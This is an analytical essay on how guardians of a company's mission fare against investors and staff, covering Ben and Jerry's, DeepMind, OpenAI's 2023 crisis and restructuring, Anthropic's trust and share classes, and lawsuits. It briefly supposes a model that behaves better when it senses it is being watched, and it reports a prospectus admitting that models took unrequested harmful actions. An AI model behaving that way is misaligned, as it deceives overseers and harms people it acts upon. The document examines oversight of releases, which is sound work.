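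The two legal scholars found only three firms that have both guardians and investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had a public fight with investors, so most of the evidence comes from the other two. DeepMind's founders tried to get a similar arrangement from Google and failed.

### Ben and Jerry's under Unilever

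Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. The conglomerate Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed, as part of the deal, to an unusual board in which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats and Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

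The agreement gave the independent board primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, including the power to block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and anything else not assigned to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff. Many decisions about the mission are also business decisions, so the two sides were likely to clash.

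The mission directors at Ben and Jerry's kept their clashes with Unilever private for two decades. They say their objection stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. At times they considered suing.

### The 2021 decision on Israel

Activists had pressed Ben and Jerry's board since about 2014 to stop sales in Israeli settlements, and in July 2020 the board resolved to do so. On July 19, 2021, Ben and Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The licence was due to expire at the end of 2022.

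The announcement also said the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had that line added against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the line did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. Fried and Reiter argue that the brand could therefore leave the settlements only by leaving Israel.

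The directors said that selling in occupied territory was inconsistent with the company's values. The company's articles partly support this view by describing a mission to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". Fried and Reiter reply that the same articles call the mission "nonpartisan", and that the priorities listed in the sale agreement concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk. Both readings are defensible. A mission this broad lets its guardians claim authority over almost any subject, and the AI companies' mission to "benefit humanity" is even broader.

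The decision hurt Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, as did some of Unilever's shareholders, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

Unilever's losses from the dispute are harder to estimate. Fried and Reiter report that almost $10 billion of its market value disappeared in a very short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, and early in 2022 it failed in a bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Fried and Reiter count the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences of the dispute, but they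 cite a Reuters report whose headline attributes it to the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute therefore accounts for only part of the fall in market value, and how large a part is unknown.

### How Unilever got around the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end these sales had led to this settlement. The directors could still say that Zinger did not get the English trademark and now sells his own product, not theirs. But they did not regard this as a success, and on July 5 they sued Unilever for breaking the purchase agreement.

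In the settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

This settlement led to another lawsuit in November 2024. The directors alleged that Unilever had blocked the donations, failed to pay the farmers and censored Ben and Jerry's statements on Gaza. They later added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the executive had resigned. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected Mittal's first choices for the donations.

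In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years of service and counted the years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. For 25 years only the independent directors could remove one of their own, but Magnum got all of them off the board in about six weeks by changing the bylaws.

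The directors sued to undo this, but on August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the purchase agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf. The ruling shows a serious weakness in the original design, which gave the independent directors wide powers but little ability to enforce them.

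Days later, Ben and Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in civil rights and social justice, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Cohen said the company had added them improperly and was undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The company also plans to replace its charitable foundation, whose funding Unilever cut off in 2025 after a dispute over an audit.

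Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders also asked for protections when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It did not publish the board's membership, and press accounts describe a single meeting, which Elon Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015, before he helped start OpenAI.

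Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that an agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. But the agreement was confidential, and this power would matter only once AGI existed.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered one that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and that spring Demis Hassabis told staff the effort was over. A panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

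By then the founders had little to bargain with. They had already sold their shares, and DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, a loss only Google was likely to cover. They could have threatened to leave, but they would have had to find another source of money and computing power. A contract gave the directors of Ben and Jerry's their main powers from the day of the sale, whereas DeepMind's founders tried to win most of theirs afterwards, when Google had no need to agree.

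### What OpenAI's directors controlled

At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit board was in charge before any investor arrived. When donations proved too small, the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit.

The cap on investors' returns was generous. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that 100 times Microsoft's eventual $13 billion investment is $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap limited Microsoft's returns.

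The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit kept full control of its subsidiary. They could dismiss the chief executive and direct the whole business, powers the directors of Ben and Jerry's never had. They chose their own successors, most of them could not hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and they apparently had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

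But OpenAI also moved its employees into the subsidiary and gave them equity. If the company became more valuable, the staff could become rich, but most of the directors would gain nothing.

### Five days in November 2023

The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and took him back the following Wednesday.

| Date | The board | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | Dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive | Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigns; Microsoft gets a few minutes' notice |
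| November 18 | Negotiates with Altman and senior managers | Microsoft and other investors press for his return |
| November 19 | Replaces Murati with Emmett Shear and defends its decision | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues |
| November 20 | Faces demands to resign | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft |
| November 22 | Reinstates Altman; all but one of the directors agree to go | Microsoft later gets a non-voting observer on the board |

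The four directors who removed Altman said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. For example, they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Press reports also described fears that he was commercialising the technology too fast. They said he had clashed with one director, Helen Toner, over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But the board did not publicly cite safety as its reason, and it offered staff little evidence for its complaint.

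One executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. A director answered that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer may well have been legally correct, but it was a poor way to win over people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

Much of the staff's wealth depended on a pending share sale. Employees had had few chances to sell their equity, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of it. After Altman's dismissal, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero. Thrive led the investors' campaign to bring Altman back. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation a year earlier.

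Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by promising them all jobs. It was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

It is unclear how many employees signed for the money. Some presumably signed because they admired Altman, feared for their projects or followed their colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of these events is speculation. But even if all 700 had signed out of loyalty, the board's position would have been just as weak, because it could not run an AI company without them.

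### The theory that guardians do too little

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments even when many shareholders value them. Hart later signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

In a made-up example, a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her shares decide the outcome, and she feels responsible only to that extent, she weighs the pollution as if it cost her half a cent. She sells, the others reason the same way, and the bidder takes over the company. Like Glover's bandits, each shareholder contributes almost nothing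 to the harm they cause together. Anticipating such a bid, a board that wants to keep its job will start polluting before a bidder appears.

One remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so. *Amoral Drift* argues that they may have solved the wrong problem, because they had also given large stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". A shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but engineers and suppliers of computing power can stop the work. Equity also gives employees more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth, whereas those paid only a salary would prefer a stable employer.

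*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to weaken this incentive:

- A company could award staff more shares if it meets safety goals. But someone has to measure safety, and an award that pays out after three years does not penalise harm that appears after ten.
- It could pay them in cash, and raise the cash from bonds that cost it more if it abandons its mission. But few investors would buy such bonds, and AI companies need far more money than those few could supply.

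The theory explains OpenAI's reversal well. It also fits DeepMind, where the company that funded it decided how independent its researchers could be. It fits Ben and Jerry's badly, because the directors there did not shift towards profit and instead fought their owner for more than four years over a cause that was bound to cost it money.

### The theory that guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in to money, but they also worry that guardians may make reckless decisions. Little restrains them, because they answer to nobody and no one can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. A reckless decision may cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors while also achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call the chance of this "Ben and Jerry's risk".

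Fried and Reiter argue that the same thing happened at OpenAI. The board came close to wiping out the investors. Altman kept his job, and most of the directors who had worried about him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies. OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result".

Harm to investors doesn't show that an arrangement failed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians who cost investors money but advanced the mission would be working as intended, and OpenAI had warned its investors that they could lose everything. The theory therefore depends on the claim that the guardians harmed the mission.

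For Ben and Jerry's, this claim is fairly strong, because Zinger's position improved. For OpenAI, it depends on what would have happened if the board had done nothing. The directors who left had already found they could not rely on what Altman told them, so keeping their seats might have achieved little. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding his return, and they might have left eventually anyway. The board lost its influence by acting, but it is unclear how much it would have had otherwise.

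Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check his more contestable judgements, such as how far the directors departed from their mission, but it does not undermine the documented history.

### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and a sample of three

Self-appointed trustees have controlled other large companies for decades without such trouble. Fried and Reiter set these companies aside because none combines outside investors with a mission that sharply conflicts with profit.

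| Company | Who protects the mission | Outside investors | Sharp conflict between mission and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A trust that supports a school | Yes | No, because the school depends on Hershey's profits |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that funds medical research and charity | Yes | No, because its grants depend on the company's profits |
| Patagonia | A trust with an environmental purpose | No | Possible, but there are no investors to object |
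| Ben and Jerry's | Independent directors with limited powers | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors | Yes | Yes |

The trust that controls Hershey has roughly 80% of the votes. Its trustees must keep funding the school it supports, and they would violate that duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must give the drug company a stable basis for its business, which it does mainly by keeping control. In both cases, the controlling body and the investors want the company to make money.

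This is a sensible distinction. The two companies show that self-appointed trustees can keep control for a long time, but not that they can make investors accept a large loss for the public's sake, as an AI company's guardians might have to.

However, the distinction leaves only three firms, with two failures among them. Even if they were a random sample of all the companies that might adopt guardians, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample. OpenAI has guardians because it began as a nonprofit, not because anyone thought this was the best way to run a company with investors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely, and Ben and Jerry's went two decades without a public fight.

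Successes are also harder to see than failures. If the directors' account is true, they saved the Waterbury factory in 2008 by objecting in private, and the public knows this mainly because they later described it in a lawsuit. A guardian who privately talked an AI company out of a dangerous release might leave no public record.

### Did OpenAI's guardians have real power?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because they did not control what the company needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computing power and much of the money. The staff could leave together, and California, where OpenAI is based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

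The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look. OpenAI's board went further than its practical power allowed, and staff and investors then forced it to back down, much as the theory of drift predicts. Unilever had a similar advantage over the directors of Ben and Jerry's because it controlled the staff, the website and the money. When the directors used their veto over the brand, Unilever handed the Israeli business to someone else.

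The OpenAI crisis is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is not enough. It is weak evidence about guardians who can enforce their decisions, because nobody saw how OpenAI would have behaved under a different leader.

But a lack of real power can be used to excuse any failure, and OpenAI's directors caused some of their own difficulties. They gave their largest investor almost no warning, kept their evidence from the staff and replaced their interim chief executive within two days. A better-prepared board with the same legal powers might have won, or at least negotiated a safety concession in return for taking Altman back.

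Guardians would have a better chance if the company had several suppliers of computing power and its staff had less of their wealth in its shares. They would also need a clear right to go to court. A power to delay one model might be easier to use than the power to dismiss a popular leader, because staff would lose less by accepting a delay. The power to delay would have to cover obvious workarounds, such as licensing the model to another company.

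None of this would stop employees from taking an abandoned project to a rival. Fried and Reiter expect that possibility to deter OpenAI's present guardians from holding back its research. In November 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire almost the entire company. If guardians stop a project and its builders can finish it elsewhere, the argument that "someone else would build it" becomes true partly because of the company's own staff.

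## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic as they turn to public markets

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but staff and investors forced them to take him back. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and Anthropic, which has its own structure, began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. At each company, people with a duty to the mission now choose most or all of the directors. Whether they could stop a dangerous release depends on how independent they are of the managers they would overrule and on who can take away their powers.

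### OpenAI after October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of Group's shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors got the rest. The Foundation controls Group through a right to appoint and remove its directors that is separate from its shares, so OpenAI could sell many new shares without weakening that control.

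The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This power is more direct than replacing the board, which is a slow way to stop a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the new structure took effect.

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI needed two of them not to oppose the plan: Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, its legal home, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to the use of ChatGPT and asked for information about its safety precautions and governance. They let the restructuring go ahead the following month on terms that included these:

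- When Group's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release.
- The committee's chair does not sit on Group's board but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

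The rule about safety decisions is stricter than the balancing duty Delaware places on every PBC. But someone has to classify each decision as safety or commercial. Releasing a model a month early to match a competitor is both, and directors who classify it as commercial can weigh the profit.

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on Group's board. If those seven approved a release as directors of Group, they would be unlikely to reverse it as directors of the Foundation. Kolter's committee could still halt the release, but the same seven people have a large majority on the board it belongs to. The attorneys general would hear in advance if OpenAI planned to cut the committee's powers, but it is less clear that they would hear if the board appointed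 more agreeable members to the committee.

Goldblatt argues that when a charity adopts the public benefit corporation (PBC) form, the form shields its moves toward profit. Legally, a conventional company that becomes a PBC takes on an extra duty to the public, but a charity that moves its business into one loosens a duty it already had. The charity's directors had to serve its purpose alone, and an attorney general could sue them if they diverted its assets to private gain. A PBC's directors may weigh that purpose against investors' returns.

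OpenAI only partly fits this argument, because the Foundation is still a charity and the agreed terms rule out considering profit in safety decisions. The argument applies better to decisions the terms don't cover, such as how fast to expand or how much computing power to give to research that earns nothing. An attorney general could once have challenged such choices as a misuse of charitable assets, but they now look like ordinary business judgement.

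Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. New shareholders could not replace Group's directors as long as the Foundation kept its right to appoint them. But a listing would give OpenAI a share price and make it much easier for its staff to sell their equity.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines on its cover.

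| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public, staff and founders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
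| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust's power comes from its Class T shares. At first, the trustees could elect only one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026, they have had the right to elect four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not be free to choose the director who gives them their majority.

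The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five seats were filled in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who lack technical expertise will depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

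Class F gives the founders a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three directors and decides most stockholder proposals. Issuing more shares cannot dilute that majority. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the founders would keep their majority even if they gave away nearly all their equity. They lose it once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

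Buyers of Class A shares own part of the business but have almost no say in it. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes follow those of the Class A holders.

Holders of Class N shares, including Amazon and Google, cannot vote on Anthropic's directors. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares, so together they own more than a quarter of it.

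Staff hold Class E shares in addition to any ordinary shares they own. An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These shares have no financial value, but they matter a great deal to the trust.

### Who can change or end the trust

Before the listing, investors seemed to have final authority over Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not publish the size of that supermajority. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

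The terms were still secret a month before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong writer loops (2026) searched the company's charter and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of other classes. loops reasoned that the override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on October 26.

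As Mowshowitz reads the new terms, overriding the trust requires both the founders, who vote through Class F, and the employees, who vote through Class E. Outside investors, the group critics saw as the threat, cannot override it on their own, however many Class A shares they buy.

This protects the trust well against a hostile investor, but less well against the people who run the company. They can overrule the trustees and, unlike them, have a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

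Few outsiders could go to court if Anthropic ignored the trust's terms. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that to enforce the trust agreement, investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. By a rough calculation, that many shares would have cost nearly $100 billion at the offer price, about the value of the stock Anthropic sold to the public. By comparison, a $2 million stake is enough to sue over the directors' balancing duty. The trustees, the company and the founders' company also have the right to enforce the agreement.

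### If the trust's directors wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should bring in billions of dollars, but tests suggest it behaves better when there are signs that it is being watched. The four directors chosen by the trust want to delay its release for six months, and the founders want to release it now.

1. *Management decides first.* Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. Dario Amodei, a founder, judges that they are. If the case for release rests largely on rivals' models being as dangerous, the trust can block it by refusing to approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the dispute goes to the board.
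2. *The board votes.* The trust's directors win by four votes to three and order the delay.
3. *The chief executive obeys or refuses.* If he refuses, the board can dismiss him. The founders cannot reverse this with the Class F share, because directors appoint the chief executive and stockholders do not.
4. *The founders use their general vote.* They can replace the three directors elected by that vote, but not the other four. The delay stands.
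5. *The founders appeal to the trustees.* The trustees can remove the four directors and elect others. If they side with the founders, the model goes out. If they support their directors, the delay still stands.
6. *The founders turn to the staff.* If enough employees vote with them, they can overrule the trust, and new directors can release the model. If the staff refuse, the founders have no formal way left to end the delay.

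On paper, the trust's directors can delay a model until both the employees and the founders agree to overrule them. This power is real even if the founders eventually won, because they would need time to organise a vote and would have to explain publicly why they were removing the company's main safeguard.

But the trust has a majority only when all four of its seats are filled. When loops described the board in early October, one of those seats had been vacant since May. The board could therefore have tied three to three, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. In this example, he would have released the model.

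The directors also have to find out in time to act. They have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust chose both, according to loops. But Sharma asks who makes sure that management gets the approvals it needs before going ahead, and what happens if it doesn't. He recommends that anyone who overrides a safeguard be required to record the reasons before the release.

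The staff's role is the hardest to predict. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote but got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote and can make the same threat. Many joined because they cared about safety and might well support a delay if the directors showed them the evidence. But their shares would probably be worth less during a long delay, and they would be voting against the people who built the company.

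Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If no four agreed, those votes would generally follow the investors who hold Class A shares, most of whom presumably want the profitable model on sale. A founder who opposed the release might therefore help it go ahead by abstaining, if that prevented a majority against it.

The same dispute would run differently at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
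|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release directly | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board; the trust only when its approval of a Risk Report is required |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation | The trust chooses four, the general vote three |
| Who could overcome resistance from the mission's guardians | The Foundation's other directors, by changing the committee | The founders and employees together |

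OpenAI's committee has more direct power, but the people it would overrule hold a majority on the board it belongs to. Anthropic's trustees must act mainly through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees are more separate from the company's managers than OpenAI's committee is, because they choose their own successors.

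The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, and the advance notice gives her time to object but not a veto. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

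### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's founders wrote in a letter to investors that the company keeps the option of moving more slowly if that makes its systems safer, even if it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Their example was the delayed release of Mythos, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). They also promised to keep ads out of Claude, because advertising would create pressure to hold users' attention.

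These statements warn investors that Anthropic may slow down and lose profits, but they do not oblige it to do so. The warning does make it harder for investors to complain later that a delay surprised them.

The first risk Anthropic named in its prospectus was that its models had behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways and might do so again, including by taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second was the shortage of chips and power. Listing the models' behaviour before an ordinary business problem is unusually candid for a prospectus. But Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly and treated misalignment as a mostly ordinary technical problem. He thought the company was trying to sound normal and playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

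He also read the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, which is in tension with the founders' letter. Anthropic has told investors that it may slow down for safety, and also that it will lose to rivals unless AI helps build its next models. Investors therefore have two different accounts of what it would do in a close race, and directors could cite whichever suited them.

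Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic is serving its stated public benefit. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure this, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. According to the article, Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics later accused it of abandoning the motto. Anthropic's promise has more legal force than a motto, but the law still lets the board decide how to balance the public benefit against other interests.

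Anthropic (2026) has begun to publish an annual Public Benefit Report, in which it assesses itself against five goals. Two of them are that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that safety is a universal practice backed by law. The trust adds a closing commentary. Readers can use the report to hold the company to its goals, although the company set those goals and judged its own progress.

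### New pressure from the market

Vonk expects attention to shift to quarterly results, because Anthropic used to choose when to report and now has to report regularly to investors who want a return. Shareholders who dislike a delay cannot vote out the directors, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock, and would reduce the wealth of nearly everyone with a vote on the trust's future. A founder with 240 million shares would lose about $2 billion on paper if the price fell 10% from the offer price.

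Suppliers also have influence, through contracts rather than votes. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. Rijo reports that Anthropic adds interest to the debt every quarter, normally at an annual rate of 9%, but at 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. If Anthropic issued all the notes at once, a year's interest would be about $3.9 billion at the lower rate and $5.7 billion at the higher one.

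Google's financing matters more for safety, because Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets, whose size is secret. Delaying a model would reduce revenue, so Anthropic might lose access to some of this money just when it needed to pay for the delay. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### Why a delay may now be easier to afford

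The listing also weakened some of these pressures. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, so Anthropic already has half of the $20 billion that Google had still agreed to provide. The chipmaker AMD similarly paid $2.5 billion that would otherwise have depended on how quickly Anthropic received and installed its chips.

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, including the banks' option to buy more. Zinner estimates that the company keeps about $117 billion from this and the private sale. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculated it already had, that is more than three times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September.

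Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before each launch. Anthropic could easily withstand one. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and its operating costs over the first nine months were only slightly higher than its revenue. Even if every customer stopped paying for a quarter, which a delay to one new model would not cause, the company would probably use less than a fifth of its cash, so it cannot plausibly argue that a pause of a few months would bankrupt it. A pause of several years would be different because most of its spending commitments fall due later.

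Founder control also means that an investor who wanted faster releases could not take over Anthropic or elect a friendlier board. The company has planned for the time after the founders leave, too. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so nobody could replace the whole board in one year. But founder control would protect a reckless decision by the founders as well as it would a careful one.

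The listing has already made Anthropic more open in one respect. On October 22, a *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. The trust agreement was public four days later. Anthropic had described the trust as a safeguard for humanity for three years, but it published the rules only when it wanted to sell shares.

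## Lawsuits over missions, harms and safety claims

A court can order a company to keep a promise its directors would rather drop, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Most people endangered by frontier AI have no such right. The main suits so far have come from a founder, a state, bereaved families and campaign groups. Each plaintiff has relied on a law about something else, such as charities, consumer protection or defective products, and tried to apply it to a safety commitment.

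### Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed its charity

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and sued it in 2024. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must use the property for that purpose, even if it later thinks of a better one.

Musk argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money to run a nonprofit for the good of humanity and then built a business that made people rich. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping them breach the trust. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board, and wanted any damages to go to a charitable trust.

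To decide the claim, the court would have had to settle whether the founders' early conversations and emails created a trust, and whether the later restructuring broke it. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep the organisation a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not control the company, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) adds that OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's donations had no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI thus cited competition to defend changing its legal form, much as Anthropic cited it to explain withdrawing its promise to pause.

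The trial lasted three weeks. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The evidence also included his diary from 2017, in which he wrote "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, testified about their reasons, and McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying". This evidence suggests that some of OpenAI's leaders were thinking about profit early on. It is less useful for determining whether they had made Musk a binding promise.

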